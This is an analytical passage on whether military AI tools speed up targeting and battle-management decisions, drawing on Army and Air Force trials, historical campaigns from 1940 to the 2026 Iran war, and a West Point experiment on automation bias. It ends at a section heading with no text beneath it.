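In the late summer of 2020, about 500 people gathered at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for the first Project Convergence, where they fought an imagined war set in 2035. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, where an AI program called Prometheus looked for targets. The targets appeared on a shared digital map. Another program, FIRESTORM, compared the terrain, the distances and the available weapons and recommended which to fire. It also kept two crews from attacking the same target, a conflict operators would otherwise have sorted out by phone. In one engagement, operators approved the recommendation and a prototype cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

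C4ISRNET (2020) reported the Army's claim that these tools had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network and how many times it had to relay the data. General Murray's figure of under 20 seconds, from the same summer, is for an interval that ends slightly later. Lieutenant General James Richardson, later the acting head of Army Futures Command, gave figures that differ from both in CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of a public event.

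| Reported by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | A sensor collects the data | A weapon receives the order to engage | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Breaking Defense, quoting Murray | A satellite or drone detects the target | The artillery opens fire | No matching figure | Less than 20 seconds |
| CSIS, quoting Richardson | A soldier sees the target | Rounds land on the target | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" |

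Even at a constant 1,000 meters a second, a shell would need 40 seconds to travel 40 kilometers, so a 20-second measurement must have ended before impact. Richardson's 14 minutes do run until the rounds land, but they come from exercises at the National Training Center in California, where a soldier watches an opposing force come down a valley, a different job from finding a target by satellite. Richardson did not explain whether the "seconds" that replaced them also included the flight, though for a long shot they could not have.

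The measured speedup depends heavily on the end point. Suppose a missile takes five minutes to reach its target. If staff work falls from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, that step becomes 60 times as fast. The time from detection to impact falls from 25 minutes to 5 minutes 20 seconds, so the whole process is only about five times as fast.

But both ways of counting give the same saving of 19 minutes 40 seconds. The minutes saved matter more than the multiple when the target moves. If launchers stay for 15 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, 19 percent of them are still there when a missile arrives after 25 minutes, compared with 70 percent after 5 minutes 20 seconds. That is a large improvement, and officials could make a good case by citing the minutes alone.

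The exact times are less certain. Senior developers told Fox News that the process had gone from "as much as 20 minutes" to "as little as" 20 seconds "in some cases", which compares a slow example of the old method with a fast example of the new one. For example, if the old process took 5 to 20 minutes and usually 10, and the new one takes 20 seconds to 3 minutes and usually one, the gain would be sixtyfold between the extremes but tenfold between the usual times.

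Twenty seconds also leaves little time for checking. Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found, which would have taken minutes unless the drone was already nearby. Army officials acknowledged that the AI systems were still brittle, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). A person approved every shot, but the Army does not seem to have published how many of the 20 seconds that person had or how often approvers rejected a recommendation.

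Roque (2020), who watched the final demonstration for the defense publisher Janes, described the goal in *Lessons learned* as cutting the "decision-making cycle" to 20 seconds. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, described a narrower goal of speeding up the passage of information from the sensor to the weapon. The trial did well by that measure. Software replaced phone calls, and some systems passed data directly to each other where officers had expected people to retype it. These changes saved clerical time, which officials say AI can do without affecting anyone's judgment.

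### A fast network that sometimes fails

According to Breaking Defense's *Network, GPS Will Be Jammed In Project Convergence 2021* (2020), the Army needed six weeks in the desert to get its network working, and programmers kept repairing the software throughout the exercise. On the last day, with reporters watching, two attacks failed. In one, according to C4ISRNET, a Gray Eagle drone spotted a target and ordered another drone to drop a gliding bomb on it. The Gray Eagle was supposed to steer the bomb in, but it lost its network connection and the bomb missed. In the other, a shell from the prototype cannon landed beside its target and did not explode, a failure unrelated to the network.

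Murray said the Army was designing the network for a single brigade, not for this sort of use. It connected ground units to each other and aircraft to each other well enough, but had trouble connecting ground units to aircraft. That link relied on small drones to relay the signal, and crosswinds grounded aircraft on many days. Murray was still pleased, which was reasonable because most of the equipment was experimental and trials are partly meant to find faults.

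Failures matter because the headline figure presumably describes only the runs that worked. Suppose a system takes 20 seconds nine times in ten, but half an hour the tenth time because the connection drops and the staff have to use the phone instead. It would catch 89 percent of the launchers in the example, compared with 88 percent for a system that took two minutes every time. One failure in ten would therefore cancel almost all the Army's gain from going from two minutes to 20 seconds.

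The 2020 scenario included no network jamming because the Army was connecting many of the systems for the first time. It also had no live opponent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence* (2020) described the experiment as "supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds". It also raised the question of how the Army would find and hit distant targets if an enemy blocked all access to the radio spectrum.

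The 2021 exercise was a harder test. It involved more than 110 technologies, up from about 30, and brought in all the services. More than 300 observers and analysts collected data. Each trial ran for about a week, and on Fridays the organizers deliberately degraded the communications. They also blocked GPS and some satellite links and had the equipment switch to other routes.

The Army itself caused some of the worst congestion. Colonel Toby Magsig, who designed the exercise, said that units' automatic reports of their own positions took up 96 percent of the bandwidth on some days. Halving those reports would have raised the share left for everything else from 4 percent to 52 percent. An Army colonel told Breaking Defense (2021) that some equipment in one experiment was "oversharing" and loading the network unnecessarily.

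The organizers expected the services' shared map to be an easy warm-up, but it took three weeks. Symbols arrived upside down, and a green box on the Navy's map became a red one on the Army's, with a very different meaning. The services also had no standard message to report that a target was already destroyed. Magsig pointed out that without one, an algorithm could use up its own side's ammunition on destroyed targets. A shorter sensor-to-shooter time would make that happen sooner.

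### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force's trials bear more directly on decisions because they are about choosing what to do with the data. In each two-week trial, held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and one military team wrote software for a single type of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, tried the software in simulated combat.

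In DASH-1, held in April 2025, crews had to work out what a force could do about something its sensors had found, and which of those actions would be permissible and desirable. The options ranged from attack to rescue and resupply. Crews worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that teams with the tools decided seven times as fast on average. It also reports that the software produced three times as many valid answers as people did and made errors "on par with human error". Because every crew did the unaided scenario first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The organizers could have ruled this out by having half the crews start with the tools.

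The task in DASH-2, which followed in July 2025, was to match weapons to targets. The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the trials. He is cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) as saying that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds.

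By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast at delivering a set of plans. Breaking Defense adjusted for the larger number of plans and got 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In the same article, an airman recalled that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. Each ratio may be right for the comparison behind it. The time saved, between 9 and 16 minutes per task, is easier to understand than any of the ratios.

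That saving leaves out the time needed to check the plans. Suppose a supervisor takes one minute to check each plan, whoever wrote it. The people's three plans are then ready after 19 minutes and the software's ten after 10 minutes 8 seconds, which is less than twice as fast. If the supervisor checks only the three plans that the software ranks highest, they are ready after 3 minutes 8 seconds, about six times as fast. Faster software could then save at most 8 seconds, so any larger saving would have to come from less checking.

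### Equal accuracy and more mistakes

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) announced that the software in DASH-2 had been as accurate as people. Days later, Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the mistakes were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

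Both statements can be true. If people and software each get 30 percent of their plans wrong, about one of three human plans would be bad, as would three of ten software plans. Two of the companies' tools each wrote over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At the same error rate, about 90 of those 300 would be bad. A planner with three minutes per problem could spend about half a second on each solution.

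The software ranked its suggestions so that nobody had to read all 300 plans, which makes the accuracy of the top few the most important measure. The department instead gave an overall figure for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. It added that one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. That may well be true, but a correction chosen after seeing the mistakes will always look good on the same problems, so the higher figure needs a test on new ones. The department also left out the human error rate that it said the software had matched.

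A long list of options may give less protection than it seems to, because the plans can share a flaw. If ten plans each had an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, all ten would almost never fail together. But if the program ignores clouds, every plan that needs a clear view is flawed in the same way, and a commander who rejects one may choose another of them. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors also take more expertise to catch. For example, an infrared weapon on a cloudy day looks sensible to someone who has not checked the forecast.

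Claude blamed the errors mostly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. That seems fair, and tools that programmers wrote that quickly in 2025 are a poor guide to what better models can do with more preparation. Claude still expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

### The trial that people lost

In DASH-3, in September 2025, the software planned faster than people and produced valid plans more often. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain devised whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange radio signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were valid, according to Henley,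 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

This is the strongest evidence in the series that a process can be faster without being less accurate. The improvement in quality matters more here than the 18 minutes saved. If a crew writes three plans and each has a 48 percent chance of being valid, it will have no valid plan for about one problem in seven. At the software's 97 percent, that almost never happens. A set of ten plans from the software would still include at least one invalid plan about a quarter of the time, but a commander who took its first suggestion would be about twice as likely to get a valid plan as one who took the crew's.

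Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of it. Because of secrecy rules, they also worked with rough substitutes for their real systems and data. The 48 percent figure therefore does not measure how well an experienced staff handles familiar work.

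It may still be a realistic figure for JADC2, which is supposed to make every service's weapons available to every commander. A staff sergeant in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he would have sent a reconnaissance plane where a satellite might have been safer, and that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Officers in a real war would face the same problem, and software that draws on the manuals could help them a great deal.

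The best program's 97 percent also depended on untimed preparation. Its makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that the software could use. If that preparation took ten hours, it would add 30 minutes to each of 20 problems but only 18 seconds to each of 2,000. It may not matter much in a long campaign with stable data, but somebody would have to keep redoing it in a war where the enemy introduces new weapons and the commander's aims change every few days.

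The simulation did not include weather, so staff added it by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. It is unclear whether this would have exposed a program that chose infrared weapons for cloudy days, the mistake Claude had described. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

This also compares the best program with typical people, so luck may account for part of the program's lead. If six equally good programs each had an 85 percent chance of producing a valid plan and wrote 30 plans, the highest score among them would average about 93 percent. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect the best program to do a little worse next time.

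Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 steps took an hour in total, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by less than a quarter. In January 2026, Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for planning staffs to use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the programs' output "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

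### Longer tasks in 2026

The Air Force has since begun to join the steps together in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), held in May 2026. In each run, one company's software identified what the sensors had found, another's matched it with suitable weapons or other capabilities, and a third's wrote the courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. Ohlund said the analysis was not finished but decisions were again much faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

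Sochia's estimate works out to about ten minutes per task. A fivefold or sixfold gain is much smaller than the 120-fold gain in DASH-2, but it covers a longer stretch of work that involves people, so it is probably closer to what a commander would notice. The estimate is still one captain's impression after a week's practice. Longer chains of programs also need each program to be more accurate. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and nobody catches the errors in between, the final answer is right only 73 percent of the time.

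*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, published by the U.S. Space Force, describes the MASH software as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The Army's three weeks of work on a shared map in 2021 suggest that adapting the software to other services may take some effort.

Another DASH trial, in July 2026, was more realistic in one way, because the organizers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Software from an Air Force laboratory compared the runs with and without AI as they happened. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reported in September that the trial had shown AI could speed up the kill chain, but it gave no times or error rates.

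Ohlund wants future trials to set problems that have no perfect answer, where crews must weigh one risk against another. Such problems are much closer to the ones senior commanders face, but they will be harder to score, since a percentage of "valid" plans means little when several plans are defensible. The Air Force could ask experienced officers to rank the plans without telling them which ones a machine wrote.

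### Twenty people for two thousand

The figures for the Maven Smart System measure labor rather than time. CSET's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies during the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. Its best-known finding compares the corps's 20-person cell with the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people. Army Times reported that many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history, so it is a high standard.

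A hundredfold saving in staff is impressive, even with large caveats. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps was in exercises. Communications and sensors also improved a great deal over those two decades, independently of AI. The 20 people depend on others, including the engineers who run the software and the analysts who check its labels. If 200 such people supported each 20-person cell from elsewhere, the saving would still be about ninefold.

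The comparison does not include how long either cell took on a target or how often it chose the wrong one. CSIS measures output instead. It calls the first day of strikes on Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but that output depended on aircraft, missiles and target lists as well as software.

### A better measure

A useful measure of speed would start when a sensor first detects a target and stop when the weapon takes effect or someone rightly calls off the attack. It would include the time a drone takes for a second look and the time an officer spends reviewing the evidence. Calling off a bad attack has to count as a success. Otherwise, the three minutes a crew spends discovering that a suspected launcher is a milk truck would count only as delay.

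The military should also publish the typical time and the slow cases, including attempts in which connections failed. The 14 minutes that Richardson quoted is an average, so it should be compared with the new system's average over every attempt. Alongside the times, the military should report how many real targets the force hit and missed per 100 alerts, and how many of its strikes hit something else. Judges should score plans that people and software made for the same problems, without knowing which plans came from software. The organizers should record separately how long people spent checking, because a trial that cut this time to almost nothing would look like a success if only sensor-to-shooter times were reported.

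None of the published times was measured against an opponent who was trying to be faster. The Army was firing live ammunition at Yuma, so it could not put people at the receiving end. The Air Force's simulations could include an opposing crew with its own software, jammers and decoys. This matters because the Pentagon's strategy asks for decisions that are fast relative to the adversary. A staff that cuts its time from 20 minutes to five gains very little against launchers that always move after three minutes, but a great deal against launchers that stay for ten.

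## Do faster forces win? Evidence from campaigns

Real wars have a live opponent, which the Army's and Air Force's trials lacked. But the armies, plans and terrain differ from war to war, so it is hard to tell how much of a victory came from deciding faster.

Speed can bring an advantage in an engagement, a campaign or a war. An engagement is a strike on a target or a single fight, and lasts minutes or hours. A campaign is a series of engagements with one aim, such as capturing a capital. A war ends when one side accepts terms or can no longer fight. Success at one level helps at the next, but several fast forces have won the campaign and then lost the war or failed to end it.

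| Case | What was fast | Against whom | Result of the campaign | Result of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | German armored divisions and their commanders | Allied armies under a slow French command | France signed an armistice after six weeks | Germany lost in 1945 |
| Iraq, 2003 | The American-led advance on Baghdad | A weak Iraqi army | The regime fell in under three weeks | An insurgency kept US troops there until 2011 |
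| Ukraine, since 2022 | Both sides' strikes on what they detect | Each other | A front line that moves slowly | Undecided in September 2026 |
| Iran, 2026 | American targeting and air strikes | A state with many missiles and cheap drones | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | No settlement by early December 2026 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | American air strikes and raids | The Taliban | The Taliban government fell in two months | The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 |

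### France, 1940

The German attack on France is the usual example of a faster force winning, and the fighting at Sedan supports it well. German infantry crossed the river Meuse there on May 13, 1940. That evening, before any German tanks had crossed, a French division commander received reserves for a counterattack. He spent much of the night looking for his superiors and waiting for orders, and his troops attacked after seven the next morning, just as German tanks were starting to cross a new bridge. The attack failed. Had the French taken two hours instead of about twelve, they would have met infantry without tanks. By May 20 the Germans had reached the Channel, more than 200 kilometers away, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

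French command was slow at the top as well. General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, worked from a headquarters near Paris that had no radio and relied on telephones and motorcycle couriers. Most German tanks had radios, unlike most French tanks. General Heinz Guderian, whose corps crossed at Sedan, kept pushing west when his superiors wanted him to pause.

But the French had other problems that faster orders would not have solved. The Allies had sent their best mobile forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands, including an army Gamelin had earlier held in reserve. When Winston Churchill asked on May 16 where the reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none. The troops at Sedan were mostly older reservists in unfinished defenses, and German aircraft bombed them for most of a day. Some fled that evening because of a false report that German tanks were already behind them.

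The Germans also made their most important decision slowly. Planners argued for months about where to attack, and Hitler settled on the route through the Ardennes forest in February, nearly three months before the invasion. The attack farther north was partly a lure, so a French headquarters that reacted faster to the first reports might have sent even more troops the wrong way.

The German plan and the French deployment made the breakthrough possible, and speed of command probably did a lot to turn it into a rout. But more than 330,000 Allied troops escaped through Dunkirk, helped by a German order that halted the tanks, and Britain fought on. Germany lost in 1945 to opponents with far more soldiers and factories.

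### Iraq, 2003

The American advance on Baghdad persuaded many officers that speed had become decisive. In RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), a veteran of the advance concludes that "speed kills". He describes crossing a river under smoke while engineers in boats cleared explosives. His unit held off a counterattack by several Iraqi brigades overnight. After 50 hours of fighting with little rest, it drove on and seized Baghdad's airport before the defenders could organize.

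Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, examined the broader belief that American speed, precision and awareness of the battlefield explained why the invasion of Iraq caused few coalition casualties and limited damage to the country's infrastructure. Drawing on 176 interviews with participants from both sides, he concluded that the details of the campaign did not fit this explanation, and that Iraqi weaknesses, in addition to American strengths, may have been necessary for that outcome.

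Suppose a fast attack on a badly trained army results in 150 deaths, while a slow attack on the same army, or a fast attack on a well-trained one, results in 1,500. The low figure would then require both speed and a weak enemy. A planner who attributed it to speed alone would expect 150 deaths in a fast attack on a strong army instead of 1,500. The 2003 invasion is an example of only the first case, so nobody can calculate from it how much speed contributed. Biddle's finding is consistent with speed having mattered a great deal.

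Going by the veteran's account, the Iraqi brigades may have failed because the Americans moved too fast for them, or because they would have fought badly at any pace. Hosmer (2007) also looked for causes on the Iraqi side in *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak*, a RAND study for the Air Force.

Metz, a scholar of insurgency, wrote a few years after the invasion that American policymakers and military leaders had not foreseen a long counterinsurgency campaign in Iraq. About 140 American troops had died when President George W. Bush declared major combat over on May 1, 2003, and almost 4,500 had died by the time the last troops left in December 2011. The fast invasion may have made the later war harder, because a force small enough to reach Baghdad quickly was too small to keep order in the country.

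### Ukraine since 2022

Both armies in Ukraine have become much quicker at hitting what they detect. The pilot of an armed drone can find a truck and destroy it on the same flight, so the strike may come only a minute or two after detection. Yet the front is not moving faster than it was in 2022, which suggests that shorter kill chains do not reliably produce movement.

Russia is advancing much more slowly. In 2025 it took 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometers, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and had more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. It took 481 square kilometers in June 2025 but only 30 in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026), which used figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Its gains rose to about 90 square kilometers in August, but it still could not break through and move large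 forces into the rear, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026).

Re: Russia blames the stalemate on drones, which make it almost impossible for either side to gather a large force without the other seeing and attacking it. Suppose ten armored vehicles must cross 10 kilometers of open ground at 30 kilometers an hour, which takes 20 minutes. If the defender needs 20 minutes to land its first shell, the vehicles arrive as it lands. If the defender's drones can destroy one vehicle every two minutes, none gets across.

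The attacker has drones too but gains less from them. A soldier in a bunker stays put, so a slow strike can hit him as easily as a fast one. When both sides speed up by the same amount, the benefit goes mainly to the side that is standing still. Russia's experience fits this pattern. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal's paper from the British defense institute RUSI, finds that Russia has made lasting improvements in reconnaissance and targeting but still has no coherent way to restore movement.

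Ukraine's own offensives show how much the state of the defense matters. Defence Matters, a European news site, reports rates of advance calculated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Ukrainian forces advanced 7,400 meters a day near Kharkiv in September 2022, when they surprised a thinly held part of the Russian line. At Robotyne the next summer, they advanced 90 meters a day through minefields and layers of fortifications. Ukrainian command is unlikely to have slowed enough in nine months to explain this 82-fold difference.

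The skill of drone operators also matters. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes how Ukraine was hunting the operators of Rubikon, a Russian drone force, by August 2025 and had greatly weakened it by early 2026. Russia was also expanding Rubikon quickly, which probably lowered the quality of its training. ISW thinks Ukraine's longer-range strikes and new armored attacks mark the start of a new phase, so movement may return if one side can keep the other from seeing the battlefield.

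A front that barely moves is also a success for the side trying to stop an invasion. Fast strikes have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, much as advocates of JADC2 hope they would help Taiwan. These strikes have been much less useful for retaking ground.

### Iran, 2026

The American campaign against Iran is the first large test of command at the pace JADC2 promises. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon news report *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026). About 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which appear after the aircraft have taken off and for which quick decisions matter most. US forces dealt with a new one about every 14 minutes on average.

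The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) lists four aims for the war: to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and its ability to make them, destroy its navy, end its support for armed groups abroad, and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon. On April 8, as a ceasefire began, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the military had achieved "every single objective".

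He had good evidence on the navy. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that American forces had sunk more than 90 percent of Iran's regular fleet, although about half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats survived. The campaign also seems to have reduced the danger to American forces and their allies. Admiral Cooper reported on March 21 that Iran could no longer launch missiles and drones as fast as it had in the first days. That is probably the best argument for the campaign's speed, since a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to fire.

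The campaign was less successful against Iran's missiles. Secret intelligence assessments from early May found that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and about 70 percent of its prewar missiles, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iran had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. A White House spokesperson replied that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "either delusional or a mouthpiece" for the Revolutionary Guard, but offered no other figures.

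The shortfall came mainly from having few bombs that could destroy deep bunkers, not from slow decisions. The Pentagon wanted to keep some of these bombs for a possible war with China or North Korea, so it tried to seal many of the underground sites by bombing their entrances. Iran reopened most of them.

The campaign also fell short of its nuclear aim, leaving nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium unsecured (Max Boot, *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*). *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (FDD's Long War Journal, April 2026) concluded that the United States had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some of its stated objectives.

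Iran meanwhile kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center argue that the United States won an air war of destruction high above Iran but lost a second air war, one of disruption, near sea level, where cheap drones made the strait too dangerous for tankers. A drone from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker in minutes. American ships and aircraft had moved farther away to escape Iranian attacks, so they often could not respond in time, however quickly commanders gave the order.

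Bremer and Grieco describe the American blockade of Iran as a contest of patience. Intelligence analysts expected Iran to hold out for at least 90 to 120 days, while rising fuel prices pressured Washington and its allies. A faster headquarters would do very little to win such a contest.

The campaign against Iran hit 1,000 targets on its first day, but the war was not over nine months later. By August, two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). On December 4, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, and tankers were again under attack, as CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported. Central Command said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent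 months. President Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and makes a deal unnecessary, and he may still get better terms.

A slower operation had not settled the matter either. *The Hour That Worked*, a RUSI commentary by Burak Oktenli, contrasts the campaign with the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Engineers and planners had spent years matching bombs to the sites' bunkers, and the bombers hit two of the sites in about 25 minutes. Oktenli prefers that model because people checked every target in advance, whereas on the first day of the 2026 war an American missile hit a school after the military relied on old data. The 2025 strike was commanded more carefully, but the United States still went to war eight months later, partly over the same nuclear program.

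### Afghanistan

The Taliban outlasted a faster opponent. American bombing began in October 2001, and the Taliban government lost its last major city in December. For most of the next 20 years, American forces could find and strike a group of fighters far more quickly than the Taliban could organize an attack. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021 as the Americans left.

Suppose one side is willing to fight for 20 years and the other for 60. If faster strikes double the second side's losses and halve its endurance, it can still last 30 years. Doubling its losses again would cut that to 15, and the first side would win, so speed could matter in principle. But heavier losses may also bring in new recruits, and the Taliban could reduce their losses by hiding among civilians or crossing into Pakistan. The Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* argues similarly about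 Iran that adversaries need not defeat Western forces outright if they can make continuing the war unbearable.

### Why cases cannot isolate decision speed

Armies that decide quickly are usually better in other ways too. Suppose there are 100 strong armies, which win 80 percent of their campaigns, and 100 weak ones, which win 20 percent. Speed has no effect on the result, but 80 of the strong armies are fast and only 20 of the weak ones are. If each army fights one campaign, the fast armies will win 68 and the slow ones 32. A historian who compared only speed and victory would conclude that speed more than doubles the chance of winning.

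Success can also cause speed. An army that meets little resistance covers more ground and faces fewer hard choices, so its commanders look decisive. Governments also tend to start wars when they expect to win quickly, so the record contains many fast victories over weak opponents.

The usual measures, rates of advance and targets per day, also depend on fuel, aircraft and ammunition, so they don't isolate the effect of decisions. To measure relative decision speed, researchers would need records from both sides of when each headquarters received a report, when it gave an order, and when the troops acted. The losing side's records often burn or stay secret. Comparing the same army against different defenses, as at Kharkiv and Robotyne, removes some of these problems. The comparison suggests that preparation can outweigh speed, but it cannot show how much difference faster decisions would have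 made at Robotyne.

### What a fair test would need

Repeated wargames could answer the question much better. Two teams would play the same scenario with identical forces, and the software would hold one team's orders for, say, 30 minutes longer than the other's. The organizers would choose the delayed team at random and swap the teams between games. If the delay makes no difference, each side should win about half the games, because the sides are otherwise equal.

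If the faster side won 75 percent of the time, about 30 games would probably be enough to detect its advantage. If it won 60 percent, the organizers would need about 200. People rarely play the same wargame that many times, but AI players could do it in a day or two, and a smaller number of human games could check whether people respond the same way. The organizers should also vary the scenario, because a hunt for mobile launchers and an attack on a fortified line might give opposite results. In some games, the faster team should have less time to check its information, because a real headquarters might gain its speed that way.

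No published series of wargames seems to have given one side a faster headquarters than the other. Lamparth and colleagues instead varied an AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, and Payne gave some games a deadline.

The closest evidence may be a controlled US Air Force trial from the mid-1990s, in which F-15 pilots flew thousands of mock battles against live opponents. Some pilots used only voice radio, and others used Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot what the other aircraft's radars can see. Pilots with the link shot down about two and a half times as many opponents for each loss of their own. But the link gave pilots a better picture as well as quicker decisions, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from speed. The result also comes from fighter combat, where Boyd's loop has always fitted best, and it covers only engagements, not campaigns.

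The Army could learn more about the value of speed from exercises it already runs. Brigades regularly go to the National Training Center, where they fight the same practiced opposing force on the same ground. If the Army gave some brigades new command software a year before others, in random order, researchers could compare how quickly each brigade decided and how well it did. They could also log every time a network failure delayed an order. Such delays often happen at random, so researchers could use them to measure the effect of losing ten minutes. The opposing force would need to be free to hide, wait and deceive, because an enemy that always attacks on schedule would make speed look more useful than it is.

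## Do people still judge when a machine recommends? Experiments and accidents

A headquarters can lose the benefit of faster decisions if its officers approve the software's mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to test how often officers would do so. The results are more reassuring than critics of faster decisions might expect, but no military experiment has yet shown what happens when people have less time to decide.

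### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (May 2026), by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. An adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep or change the first one. The adviser was either an AI program or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right. Each cadet did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, and some of the real ones came without advice.

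The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the public in 23 percent. The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by looking carefully. When the AI gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

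The cadets also rightly paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers had described it as thoroughly tested, and whether it was a person or a program made little difference. The description hardly affected the public.

The paper also reports a high rate of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice although they have good reason to accept it. By its count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of the easier rounds and the public in 45 percent. These figures are probably far too high. The analysis uses 516 cadet rounds, which is the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of them. If cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice,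 the AI would have contradicted them in only about 60 of those 258 rounds, but the paper counts 229 rejections. In most of these, the cadets presumably already had the right answer and kept it.

The finding on automation bias is sounder, since someone who drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one has clearly followed the AI. It has other limits, though. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. The public scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would achieve, so many may have taken the advice because they didn't know the answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they can't show West Point's training caused the difference.

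The AI was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets lost little by ignoring it. Real targeting software is presumably right far more often, which gives its users less reason to stay alert. The paper cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The cadets' low error rate may therefore rise over a month of reviewing good recommendations.

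### The earlier experiment in nine countries

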